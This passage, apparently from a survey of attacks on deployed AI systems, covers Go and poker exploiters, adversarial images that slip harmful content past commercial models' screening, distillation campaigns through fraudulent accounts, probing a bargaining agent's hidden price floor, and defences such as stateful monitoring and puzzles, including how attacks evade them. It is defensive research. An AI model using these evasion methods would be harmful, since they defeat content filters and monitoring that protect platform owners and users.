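They then tested it on 12 new opponents made in the same way, with three trials of 3,000 hands against each. It won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium strategy did with the same cards. A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that usually start a hand. Most of the gain came from one opponent that raised wildly, against which it gained 0.821. Its average gain against the other 11 was 0.04. It did worse than the equilibrium strategy against four opponents. The largest gap was against one that called slightly too often, where it did worse by 0.171 big blinds per hand. Caen and colleagues suggest that it bluffed too much against an opponent that rarely folded.

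*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained an agent by trial and error against strong versions of itself, older versions, and hand-written weak players. In Leduc, the agent averaged 1.16 big blinds per hand against 12 weak players it had not trained against. When the researchers hid the earlier hands from the same agent, it averaged 0.52, about the same as an equilibrium strategy. Observing the current opponent's earlier hands therefore accounted for more than half of its winnings. A perfect exploiter could have averaged about 1.92 against these players, so the agent won roughly 60% of the possible amount.

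It needed little play to do so. Murgoci and colleagues set the session length to 100, apparently counted in hands, since one opponent changed its style every 50 hands. But many of the weak players were extremely crude. One folded 95% of the time and another always called, and a person would recognise either pattern within a few minutes.

In Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with three cards and a single round of betting, the agent averaged 0.38 against the weak players from its training but only 0.10 against new ones. Without the earlier hands, these averages fell to 0.09 and 0.03. The new players were less exploitable, so the lower average against them doesn't by itself mean that the agent adapted badly.

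### Limiting the risk of acting early

An exploiter that acts on a few hundred hands may be wrong about the target, and the target may be setting a trap. Money already won isn't a safe allowance for such mistakes, Ganzfried and Sandholm note, because it may have come from luck. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) limit the possible loss by checking every strategy before the exploiter uses it:

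1. The exploiter groups similar situations, such as holding a pair and facing a raise, and counts the target's actions in each group.
2. For each action it calculates a range for the true frequency. The ranges allow for the fact that it checks them repeatedly, so the chance of any false alarm in the whole match is at most 5%.
3. It treats a deviation as real only if the whole range lies well outside the equilibrium frequency, by 10 percentage points in the main tests. Its model then assumes the smallest deviation that the range allows.
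4. It computes responses to the model with increasing degrees of trust, in the manner of the data biased response.
5. For each response, it calculates the most that any opponent could win from it, and it plays the response only if that loss is within a set budget.

The last step doesn't use the model, so a wrong model can reduce the exploiter's winnings but can't push its expected loss above the budget. Li and Huang tested this with an opponent that pretended to have a weakness and then played a best response to the exploiter. The exploiter lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with a budget of 0.15, and 1.25 without a budget.

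Over 800 hands against each of 24 opponents in Leduc, the exploiter gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand, out of 1.169 available to a perfect exploiter. A more cautious alternative played a suspected exploit in 10% of hands until its winnings confirmed that the exploit worked. It gained only 0.034 chips per hand, and it lost money overall to three opponents because it kept losing chips on inconclusive tests.

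The budget limits losses but doesn't reduce the number of observations needed. Many of the opponents had diffuse weaknesses, meaning small errors spread over many situations. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, detecting the gap would take about 57 observations by the Hoeffding formula. Li and Huang's method needs around 1,000 because it leaves a margin, tests 30 frequencies at once and keeps rechecking them. An 800-hand match supplied only 40 to 155 observations for each group of situations. The exploiter found something to exploit in 1 of 12 opponents with diffuse weaknesses after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000.

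| Exploiter | Game | Hands against each opponent | Gain per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganzfried and Sandholm | Limit hold'em | 3,000 | 171 to 502 millibets more than equilibrium play, against three weak programs |
| Bard and colleagues | Limit hold'em | 3,000 | 119 millibets more than equilibrium play, against imitations of 13 programs |
| Caen and colleagues | Leduc | 3,000, in each of three trials | 0.106 big blinds more than equilibrium play |
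| Murgoci and colleagues | Leduc | About 100 | 0.63 big blinds more than equilibrium play, against new opponents |
| Li and Huang | Leduc | 800 | 0.209 chips above the value that equilibrium play guarantees |

The gains aren't directly comparable, because the opponents differ so much. The three newest results also come from a game so small that they are a poor basis for estimating how many hands an attacker would need in a larger one. Leduc has 288 situations by Li and Huang's count, so 3,000 hands are about ten per situation. Limit hold'em has 3 × 10¹⁴ situations, and 3,000 hands would cover almost none of them. Li and Huang saw the effect of size when they repeated the test with ten cards and 780 situations. In this larger game, the exploiter confirmed a weakness in none of 12 diffuse opponents after 800 hands, one after 2,400 and four after 5,000. Three other opponents made blunders worth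 at least 1.3 chips per hand to a perfect exploiter, but only in a situation that rarely arose, and after 800 hands the exploiter had gained nothing from them.

Nearly all the opponents in the 2026 experiments were also artificial. In a small version of the bluffing game Liar's Dice, Li and Huang did test 12 opponents that had learned by playing. A perfect exploiter could have gained between 0.03 and 0.48 chips per hand from them, and less from those that had trained longer. After 800 hands, their exploiter's average gain was 0.0065 chips per hand.

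## Attacks on deployed systems with little or no query access

Wang and colleagues trained their cyclic exploiter only against KataGo, then tested it against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two Go programs that, like KataGo, learned through self-play. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo.

These rates are far below the 95.7% that the exploiter managed against KataGo at 4,096 visits, but too high to be luck. The exploiter otherwise plays Go like a novice, and even the best human players almost never beat either program. At the setting used for ELF OpenGo, a weaker version of the program had consistently beaten several of the world's top 30 players. The samples are small, so the true rates could be about half or double these.

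A low win rate may still be enough for an attacker who needs only one success. With a 6.1% win rate, the exploiter has a 95% chance of winning at least once in 48 games. With a 3.5% win rate, it needs 84 games for the same chance. Both totals fall within a limit of a few hundred games.

### Why a person transferred the exploit better

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of the exploiter's games and then used the same strategy without a computer's help. On the Go server KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest bot available there at the time. Pelrine also won when the bot started with three, five and nine extra stones. A human professional given nine extra stones would beat practically anyone. Pelrine then beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched with 100,000 visits per move.

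The program did worse on unfamiliar opponents partly because its search uses KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies. Against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, it kept preparing for moves they didn't play. It also has little ordinary Go skill to fall back on when a plan fails.

Pelrine had learned a strategy that doesn't need exact predictions:

1. Build a small group of stones and lure the opponent into surrounding it, which creates a ring.
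2. Surround the ring from the outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the opponent defends.
4. Meanwhile, hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

If the opponent answers unexpectedly, a strong player can pursue the same goal another way, and often has plenty of time to do so. In one game against JBXKata005, the bot's ring was trapped by move 189, but the bot kept playing until Pelrine captured the ring nearly 40 moves later.

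The two sets of results can't be compared fairly, because Pelrine's 14 wins came against JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo, the program on which the exploiter had trained. Wang and colleagues give no win rate for Pelrine against Leela Zero, which would allow a direct comparison. But other people have since used the trick to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, so people can also make it work against programs outside the KataGo family.

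### What transfer from an open system depends on

Neither Pelrine nor the exploiter needed the new opponents' weights, their networks' outputs or many games against them. Wang and colleagues infer that an attacker could learn an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one. The wins against FineArt support this, since its developer, Tencent, has not released the program for others to run.

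The exploiter trained entirely against copies of KataGo, with no limit on the number of games. The owner of a closed program can limit games against it but can't stop an exploiter from training against an open one.

Transferring an attack requires an open system that is similar to the target and shares the same weakness. Even two versions of the same program may not share a weakness. The cyclic exploiter worked well against a KataGo network taken about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one.

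A shared weakness can also disappear with further training. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the cyclic trap was already under way. The original exploiter won 5.8% of 2,050 games against a network from May 2023 when KataGo searched with 11 visits, and none of 50 games when KataGo searched with 32.

Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter further against the newer networks, using about half the compute of its original training. Its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. They could do this because the newer networks were public too. If a company had patched a private program in the same way, an attacker with only the old public version would have had no copy of the patched one to train against.

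### Commercial models that read images

Many commercial language models also accept images, and attackers can find good public substitutes for the component that processes them. These models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and may describe a slightly altered photo of a panda as a dog. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested this in October on OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 (*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, 2026).

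The study compared two routes. In both, the attacker computes the alteration with public image networks and uses a language model's answers to decide which parts of the picture to change most. The direct route sends the target 121 queries per picture to get these answers, which costs about $0.15 for GPT-5 and $0.21 for each of the other two targets. The other route sends the same 121 queries to Qwen3-VL, a free model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

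The table compares these attacks with two older methods. One uses only public image networks, and the other repeatedly adjusts the picture based on the target's outputs.

| Method | Queries to the target per picture | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, public image networks only | 0 | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| Local stand-in | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| Direct route, fewer queries | 61 | 90% | 79% | 59% |
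| Direct route | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| Direct route, more queries | 361 | 96% | 87% | 71% |
| Older method, adjusting to the target's answers | 800 | 3% | 2% | 0% |

Querying the target 121 times raised success by only 4 to 6 percentage points over using the local stand-in alone. With 100 pictures per test, differences of that size could be due to chance. An attacker limited to 61 queries would have done slightly better using only the stand-in. The older method failed almost completely with 800 queries, so the number of queries is a poor measure of an attack's strength unless one also knows how the attacker uses them.

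The language model's answers made a large difference only against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without them, the new attack succeeded on 19% of pictures. Consulting any capable model produced most of the improvement, and consulting the target itself added only the last 6 percentage points.

The headline rates use a generous definition of success, counting any attack where an automatic judge gave the descriptions of the altered picture and the intended picture a similarity score of at least 0.3 out of 1. On the direct route, only 39% of GPT-5's descriptions matched at least two of three keywords for the intended picture, and 22% matched all three.

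The success rates also depend on how much the attacker may change the picture. The main tests allowed each colour value to move by up to 16 steps out of 255. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy halved this limit to 8, the direct route's success rate fell from 97% to 82% on GPT-5 and from 70% to 5% on Claude.

The pictures still worked when uploaded by hand through the three companies' websites, which process images in undisclosed ways. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested 100 pictures from the stand-in route this way and report that 92% of the attacks succeeded.

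In a larger study from September, *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three public image networks to prepare 1,000 pictures without querying the targets, then tried them on ten commercial models. Under a stricter similarity threshold of 0.5, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, ranging from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok 4.3.

Two older methods averaged success rates of 36.2% and 44.0% with the same three networks. Better use of the same public material therefore roughly doubled the success rate, and no limit on queries to the targets could have prevented this increase.

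Keeping a model's weights private didn't help either. The four models that Nie and colleagues list as proprietary, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, averaged 81%, and the four they list as having published weights averaged 77%. This makes sense, since the attack didn't use either group's weights.

Altered images can get past models that screen for harmful content. In a separate test, Nie and colleagues altered images of violence, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking scenes. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

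The image studies are good evidence that closed models share weaknesses with public ones, but their success rates don't carry over to games. An altered picture has to work only once, while an exploiter has to keep its plan working as the target replies, often for more than a hundred moves. Each unexpected reply can spoil the plan, which may be one reason the Go program transferred so much less well than the altered pictures.

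### Copying through thousands of accounts

When no public model is a close enough stand-in, an attacker can try to train one on the closed system's answers. Training one model on another's outputs, which AI companies call distillation, is a normal way for a company to make a cheaper version of its own model, but several companies have accused competitors of secretly doing it to theirs.

The fullest public figures come from Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and the model's response. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

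That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, but the number varied widely. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so it must have sent thousands of prompts through each.

Much of this traffic passed through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network operated more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

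Many of the prompts looked harmless. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because variations of these prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated bursts. Anthropic traced the campaigns to particular companies through internet addresses and other technical data, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their systems.

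Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but not necessarily early. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes a September report in which Anthropic linked Moonshot to 5,380 fraudulent accounts and counted more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. In some of these, Moonshot allegedly passed its own customers' questions to Claude, presented the answers as its own and kept the exchanges as training data.

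If all 23 million exchanges went through those 5,380 accounts, each account averaged about 46 a day over the three months. A busy programmer could plausibly send that many, so a daily cap low enough to stop the campaign would also have limited some ordinary customers.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the American broadcaster CNBC that the warning signs include accounts that send thousands of requests instead of a few dozen, and large numbers of new accounts that appear at the same time. According to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, a Romanian account of the interview, Klein thinks copying is very hard to stop completely but worth slowing down.

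Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and nobody outside the company has audited these numbers. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, which Anthropic also accuses, did not respond to CNBC's requests for comment, and China has publicly rejected the claims. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts, and eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a warning in which three American government agencies accused six China-based companies of running copying campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

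Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives an early estimate that new methods had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that copiers harvest by around 90 to 99%. This reasoning, the text Claude writes while working through a problem before it answers, is especially valuable for training another model. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, and it said its filters wrongly block less than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

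The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the new measures include usage caps and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic acknowledges that it has turned away significant revenue as a result. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that Anthropic sometimes bans accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign. It also points out that Anthropic measured the 90 to 99% reduction in attacks itself and only on its own platform, so the attackers may have moved to other suppliers.

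Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that copiers also buy logs of conversations that other people have had through legitimate accounts. Anthropic has accused another Chinese company, SenseTime, of training on Claude transcripts from such vendors. A buyer of logs has observation-only access, but account limits don't stop them, and the model's owner sees nothing unusual.

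All of these campaigns aimed to copy useful abilities, and none is known to have produced an exploiter, but their size can be compared with the training of the exploiters that beat KataGo. If one exchange counts as one move and the target makes 100 moves per game, 16 million exchanges amount to 160,000 games. That is more than the passing exploiter played against KataGo in training, but less than a sixth of what the cyclic exploiter played, even without counting the network evaluations that both used for planning.

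### Poker tables and bargaining agents

Poker sites have a reason to restrict observation, because players can profit from studying their opponents' past hands. Some sites hide players' names, and some ban collecting hand records.

If players' names are hidden, an attacker can't combine observations of an opponent from different sessions. If a typical session lasts 500 hands, the attacker will usually have at most 500 hands on any opponent. Johanson and Bowling's exploiter gained very little from 1,000 observed games against a strong program, so hiding names would have protected that program well. Hiding names would protect a crude player less, since an attacker with several prepared strategies may find a good one within a session.

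Hiding players' names also protects an agent less if its copies fill many of the seats. If nine in ten players are copies of the same agent, an attacker can pool all the anonymous hands, and about 90% of the records will show the target's play.

A ban on collecting records works only to the extent that it is enforced. Players always see the hands they play, so a group of them can secretly pool their records. The trade in chatbot logs suggests that others will sell such records if there are buyers.

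An agent that negotiates prices is more like a game opponent than an image-reading model is, because it responds to each offer and one side's gain is often the other's loss. Suppose a language-model agent is selling an item and has secret instructions to accept any offer above a minimum between $50 and $100. A buyer could offer $75, then start a new negotiation and offer $62.50 if the agent accepted or $87.50 if it refused, and keep halving the range this way. If the agent is consistent, doesn't remember earlier negotiations and lets the buyer back out of accepted offers, six negotiations are enough to find the minimum to within $1.

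The buyer needs more negotiations to learn how an agent responds if it sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses the same offer. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the chance of acceptance to within 10 percentage points takes about 185 negotiations for one price and about 1,100 for six, which the agent's owner might well notice if none ended in a purchase.

None of these cases gives the metered cost of training an exploiter against somebody else's deployed agent, but the image study's prices allow a rough estimate for an attacker that practises on a stand-in. If the bargaining agent runs on a commercial language model, the attacker can rent the same model and write its own version of the seller's instructions. In the image study, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy paid $0.0013 to $0.0018 per query. At that price, 10,000 practice negotiations with ten replies each would cost roughly $130 to $180,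 although long negotiations would cost more because the model has to reprocess the conversation before each reply.

The attacker would pay the model's provider to practice on a stand-in, and the agent's owner would see none of that practice. The stand-in would lack the owner's secret instructions, including the minimum price, so the attacker would still need some live negotiations to learn them. The owner's query limit would apply only to those negotiations.

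## Tests of limits, prices and detection as defences

Query limits, prices and monitoring protect an agent if they make an exploit cost more than it earns. The cost of an attack is

D + Qp + Ff + L

An attack is profitable if D + pQ + fF + L is less than gn. D is the fixed cost of development, such as computers, labour and the first accounts. The attacker makes Q queries at a price of p each. The owner's monitoring flags F of these as suspicious, and each flag costs the attacker f, for example because the owner closes an account. L is the money the attacker loses to the target while probing it, which can be the largest cost in poker. The attacker gains g from each use of the exploit and uses it n times before the owner fixes the weakness.

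Suppose an exploiter needs a million games, about as many as the cyclic exploiter played against KataGo, and each game costs 0.1 cents. Monitoring flags one game in 5,000, and each flag costs the attacker a $5 account. If the attacker has no other losses while probing, the attack costs $3,000 for development, $1,000 for games and $1,000 for flagged accounts, or $5,000 in total. At a gain of $10 per use, it breaks even after 500 uses. Doubling the price of a game raises that to 600 uses, and flagging ten times as many games raises it to 1,400. If the owner fixes the weakness within 400 uses, the attack is unprofitable even at the original price and detection rate.

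A limit on speed delays the attacker rather than costing it money. If each game lasts ten seconds, a million games take 116 days on one account and just over a day on a hundred. The delay matters most if the target changes in the meantime. If a new version comes out every month, an attacker needs only four accounts playing around the clock to finish before the next one, or 34 if the owner also caps each account at 1,000 games a day.

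| Defence | Effect on the attacker | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Higher price per game | Raises p | They pay the same price |
| Cap on games per account | Requires more time or more accounts, which raises D | Heavy users have to wait |
| Monitoring and bans | Raises F and f | Some lose their accounts through false alarms |
| Computing puzzle before each answer | Raises p, in computing time | Short delays, longer on slow devices |
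| Less informative answers | Raises Q | The agent may perform worse |
| Patching or retraining | Lowers n, and makes the attacker pay part of D and Qp again | The agent may perform slightly worse |

### Charging for play

Attacks on image classifiers have been cheap for years. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) put the cost of making an undefended service mislabel one picture at about $20, based on the $1.50 per thousand queries that Google's image service charged at the time. In 2026, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy paid a similar price, between $1.30 and $1.80 per thousand queries, for far more capable models.

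With an agent, however, one query may be a long episode. An episode with 100 replies at $0.0015 each costs 15 cents, so a million episodes cost $150,000. If the price of each reply rises in proportion to the length of the conversation the model must reprocess, the 100 replies together cost 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 times as much as the first, or about $7.60. A million episodes would then cost about $7.6 million, although a discount for repeated text would reduce this.

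Ordinary prices may therefore already stop an attacker from playing a language-model agent as often as Wang and colleagues' exploiter played KataGo. They are much less of an obstacle to an attacker that needs only 10,000 episodes, which would cost between $1,500 and $76,000 on the same assumptions, and they don't affect practice against a surrogate.

Raising the price to deter attackers is expensive for everyone else. Suppose an agent has 100,000 customers who each play 20 games a month, and the price rises by one cent a game. An attacker that plays a million games pays an extra $10,000, but the customers together pay an extra $20,000 every month, whether or not anyone is attacking.

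The owner could instead charge heavy users more, for example by giving each account 1,000 cheap games and making later ones very expensive. An attacker would then open a new account after every 1,000 games. If an account costs $5, this adds half a cent per game, however much the owner charges for game 1,001. A surcharge on heavy use can't cost the attacker more per game than the price of a new account divided by its number of cheap games. To raise that limit, the owner has to make accounts harder to get or offer fewer cheap games, and both affect new customers.

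### Monitoring linked queries

An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a particular photograph usually sends it thousands of slightly different versions of that photograph. No single version is proof of an attack, but the series is unusual. Stateful detection means keeping a record of past queries and looking for such a series. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's version works as follows:

1. A neural network converts each picture into 256 numbers. Its training makes the numbers similar for pictures that look alike, even if someone has rotated one of them or made it brighter.
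2. The detector finds the 50 most similar pictures that the same account has sent, and calculates their average distance from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the owner closes the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries so that the attacker can't tell which one gave it away.

A standard attack needed an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms. Chen and colleagues then tried attacks that disguised their queries. The best of these still set off 97 alarms and succeeded only 76% of the time. If every alarm closes an account, a successful attack on one picture with this method uses up around 97 accounts.

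They also calculated what the same attacker would need to do to avoid every alarm on a single account. If the detector remembers the last 10,000 pictures, the attacker has to replace them with unrelated ones 97 times, which takes about 970,000 queries and costs about $1,500. If the detector remembers everything from the past 100 hours, the attacker has to wait out that period 97 times, which takes more than a year. Both figures assume the attacker somehow knows when the next alarm is due. Storing 10,000 converted pictures cost the owner less than a tenth of a cent per user per month.

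Staying undetected costs $1,500, but an attacker may not mind being detected. If accounts cost less than about $15 each, losing 97 of them is cheaper than avoiding detection. The protection therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to open an account.

Even a low rate of false alarms can harm many honest users. Chen and colleagues set the detection threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger an alarm. If false alarms are independent and each one closes an account, an honest customer who sends 1,000 pictures has only a 37% chance of keeping their account. Chen and colleagues accept that a real service might need a lower rate, but lowering it would also let more attacks through.

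*Blacklight*, a defence by Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), compares queries across all accounts, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. It gives each picture a fingerprint, a set of short codes calculated from samples of its pixels. Similar pictures share many codes, and nobody can work backwards from a code to find a change that would alter it. Blacklight can compare codes fast enough to search millions of past queries. When a new fingerprint matches an old one too closely, it rejects the query but leaves the account open. The owner clears the stored fingerprints every day or two.

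In Li and colleagues' tests, Blacklight usually detected an attack within two to six queries. It then flagged more than 90% of the remaining queries in most attacks. The earlier detector, which clears an account's history after each alarm, flagged under 2%. When attackers carried on after detection, none succeeded against Blacklight, while 78% to 100% succeeded against the earlier detector.

Later attacks did much better. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues found that one typical attack needed about 900 queries against an unprotected classifier and about 1,500 against one protected by Blacklight. The extra queries added less than $1 to the cost of the attack at the prices of the time, and in the hardest case monitoring added about $18. An owner can make Blacklight more sensitive by raising its threshold, but when Feng and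 colleagues did so, the share of ordinary pictures it wrongly matched rose from 0.2% to 0.9%.

### Why flagged queries need a separate count

A content filter can detect many attacks without comparing queries. Someone trying to get a pornographic picture past a filter has to keep testing versions of it, and each version the filter detects itself violates the site's rules. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) therefore proposes measuring an attack's cost as Qp + Ff, instead of by the number of queries alone.

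Debenedetti and colleagues used the published rules of social media sites to estimate how much more a flagged query harms an attacker than an ordinary one. Facebook blocked an account from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users upload up to 1,000 photographs to one album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after repeated violations. They conclude from these rules that one flagged query harms an attacker as much as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones.

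Existing attacks are wasteful by this measure, because at least half of their queries are usually flagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues changed several attacks so that they made fewer flagged queries and more harmless ones, then tried one on a commercial filter:

| Attack on the filter | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed at seven violations each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 225 | 172 | About 25 |
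| Changed to avoid flags | 311 | 79 | About 12 |

The changed attack makes 86 more queries but 93 fewer flagged ones, so it is cheaper whenever a flag costs more than about one ordinary query. Another of their attacks cut flagged queries by less than half but made at least 350 times as many queries in total, so it saves money only if flags are extremely expensive.

A defence can therefore force an attacker to use more queries and still leave the attack costing less than the owner expected, if few of the extra queries carry a penalty. Raising f directly increases the cost of penalised queries, which is the expensive term. Anthropic does this by charging for blocked queries without closing the account, which also makes false alarms less harmful to honest customers.

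### Detecting an exploiter that plays by the rules

An exploiter on a game server plays only legal moves, so the owner has no forbidden content to look for. Searching for similar queries is also less promising than it is against image attacks, where the queries resemble each other because the result must still look like the original picture. An exploiter can use any legal moves that win.

Chen and colleagues describe the same gap for images. Their classifier mislabelled 8% of ordinary pictures, so an attacker who would accept any mistake would find one after trying about 13 unrelated pictures. There would be no series of related pictures for the detector to pick up.

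Honest players produce many similar games. Thousands of people play the same Go openings, and students repeat a position to learn it, so a detector that compared whole games would flag many honest players. It might do better by looking only for positions that are rare in ordinary games, such as the large ring of stones in the cyclic attack. The owner would still have to distinguish exploiters from beginners, who also create strange positions.

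The results of games may be a better signal. The cyclic exploiter beats a superhuman program but plays like a novice. An owner could estimate each account's skill from its moves and flag accounts that win far more often than a player of that skill should. If the owner closed each account after ten such wins, an exploiter that won half of its million training games would use up 50,000 accounts, which would cost $250,000 at $5 each. The same rule would limit the finished exploit to ten wins per account.

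This method would detect very little at the start of training, when an exploiter loses nearly every game, as a beginner does. It would also work poorly in games with a lot of luck. An exploiter that wins 28 millibets per game in limit hold'em needs about 176,000 games to confirm its edge, and the owner would need about as many to notice it from results alone. With a bargaining agent, the owner would have to distinguish an exploiter from a customer who is good at haggling.

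Chen and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Debenedetti and colleagues all tested image classifiers, so the cost of 50,000 accounts is illustrative rather than measured. That cost depends most on how many times an account can win before the owner acts. If the owner waits for 1,000 wins instead of ten, the attacker's cost falls from $250,000 to $2,500.

### Making users solve puzzles

An owner can also require users to do some computation before they receive each answer. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) propose this as a defence against copying a classifier in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*. The user's computer has to find a piece of text that, when added to a message from the server, produces a binary code beginning with k zeros. The codes look random, so the computer has to guess. It needs 2^k guesses on average, so each additional zero doubles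 the work, while the server can check the result with a single calculation.

The difficulty of the puzzles depends on how much the user seems to be learning. The owner trains a group of models on its own data and has them vote on each query. The more they disagree, the more the answer reveals about that data. The server keeps a running total of how much each user's queries have revealed, and gives harder puzzles to users whose total is unusually high compared with an ordinary user's after the same number of queries.

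Dziedzic and colleagues tested the scheme on four image datasets against eight kinds of copying. The attackers' totals rose up to seven times as fast as ordinary users'. The puzzles multiplied attackers' computing by up to 100, and ordinary users' by less than two. The answers stayed exactly as accurate as before, an advantage over defences that distort them.

A hundredfold increase is the best case. Attackers with plenty of the kind of data ordinary users send can copy a classifier with fewer than 10,000 queries. Their queries should look ordinary to the server, so it is unlikely to give them harder puzzles. Attackers who have to invent their data use between 2 million and 20 million queries and stand out much more. The scheme also keeps a separate total for each user, so attackers can reset theirs by opening a new account.

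Computing time is cheap, too. If an exploiter has to solve a ten-second puzzle before each of a million games, it needs about 2,800 processor-hours, which cost around $140 at five cents an hour. To add $10,000 to the exploiter's costs, the owner would have to set puzzles that take an average of 12 minutes per game. The same puzzle may take much longer on a customer's phone than on a rented server.

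It isn't obvious how to adjust puzzle difficulty for a game-playing agent. The owner could have several versions of the agent vote on each position, and set harder puzzles for players who keep reaching positions where the votes differ. But the cyclic exploiter also worked well against a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training. Versions that share a weakness may all choose the same bad move, which would give the exploiter easy puzzles in the positions where it wins.

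### Giving away less with each answer

The owner of a game-playing agent can't hide its moves but can make them less predictable. *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2021) does this to make an agent harder to copy. With probability δ, the agent takes the action it rates highest. Otherwise, it chooses at random among the other actions whose estimated value is within ρ of the best, or takes the best action if there are none.

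The expected loss at each step is at most (1 − δ)ρ. With δ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.01, that is 0.003, or 0.6 points over 200 steps in which the agent can earn one point each. This limit depends on how accurate the agent's own estimates are. Piazza and Behzadan point out that it applies to the expected loss, not the agent's actual loss in play.

The loss in performance can be small in an easy task. In Cart-Pole, under several settings, their agents took the lower-rated action on 279 to 1,345 of 2,000 timesteps and still kept the pole up for all ten episodes. Under another setting, they lasted 1,938 of the 2,000 timesteps. A nearly upright pole can stay up after an occasional wrong push, but a lower-rated action may do more damage in a game that a single move can decide.

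The benefit is less clear. In Cart-Pole and two Atari games, copies that learned from the randomised agents generally did worse than copies that learned from ordinary ones, but mainly early in training. This suggests that randomness slows copying but doesn't prevent it. Piazza and Behzadan calculate that an attacker who can return to the same state needs an average of 1/δ observations to see the agent's preferred action, which is only 1.4 when δ = 0.7. The attacker also has to work out which action is preferred. About 46 observations are enough, by the Hoeffding formula, to tell an action with a probability of 70% from one with 30%, with a 5% chance of error.

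Piazza and Behzadan tested imitation, not exploitation. An exploiter that trains directly against the agent can learn what tends to beat its random mix of actions without identifying its preferred action. The randomness makes results noisier, so the exploiter needs more games, but the weakness remains. If an agent wrongly evaluates a trapped group of stones as safe, its estimates for many moves will be wrong in the same way, and choosing randomly among those moves will save the group only by luck.

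Zhuang and colleagues' defence against Stealthy Imitation answers out-of-range queries with random actions, and it has a much larger measured effect. The table shows the reward the stolen copies earned after 50 million queries, as a share of the original agent's reward.

| Simulated robot | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 98% | 0% |
| Walker2D | 101% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 47% | 4% |

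The attack fails because it can no longer find the normal inputs. The gap between its estimate of those inputs and the true ones shrank by 75% to 83% without the defence, but grew slightly with it.

The defence may still harm legitimate users, depending on how the owner defines a valid query. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, the limits were the lowest and highest values seen in training. If a real machine got slightly hotter than it ever did in training, its controller would start acting at random just when it needed to respond sensibly. The owner could add a margin around the limits, but an attacker's queries within that margin would also get useful answers.

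### Changing the target

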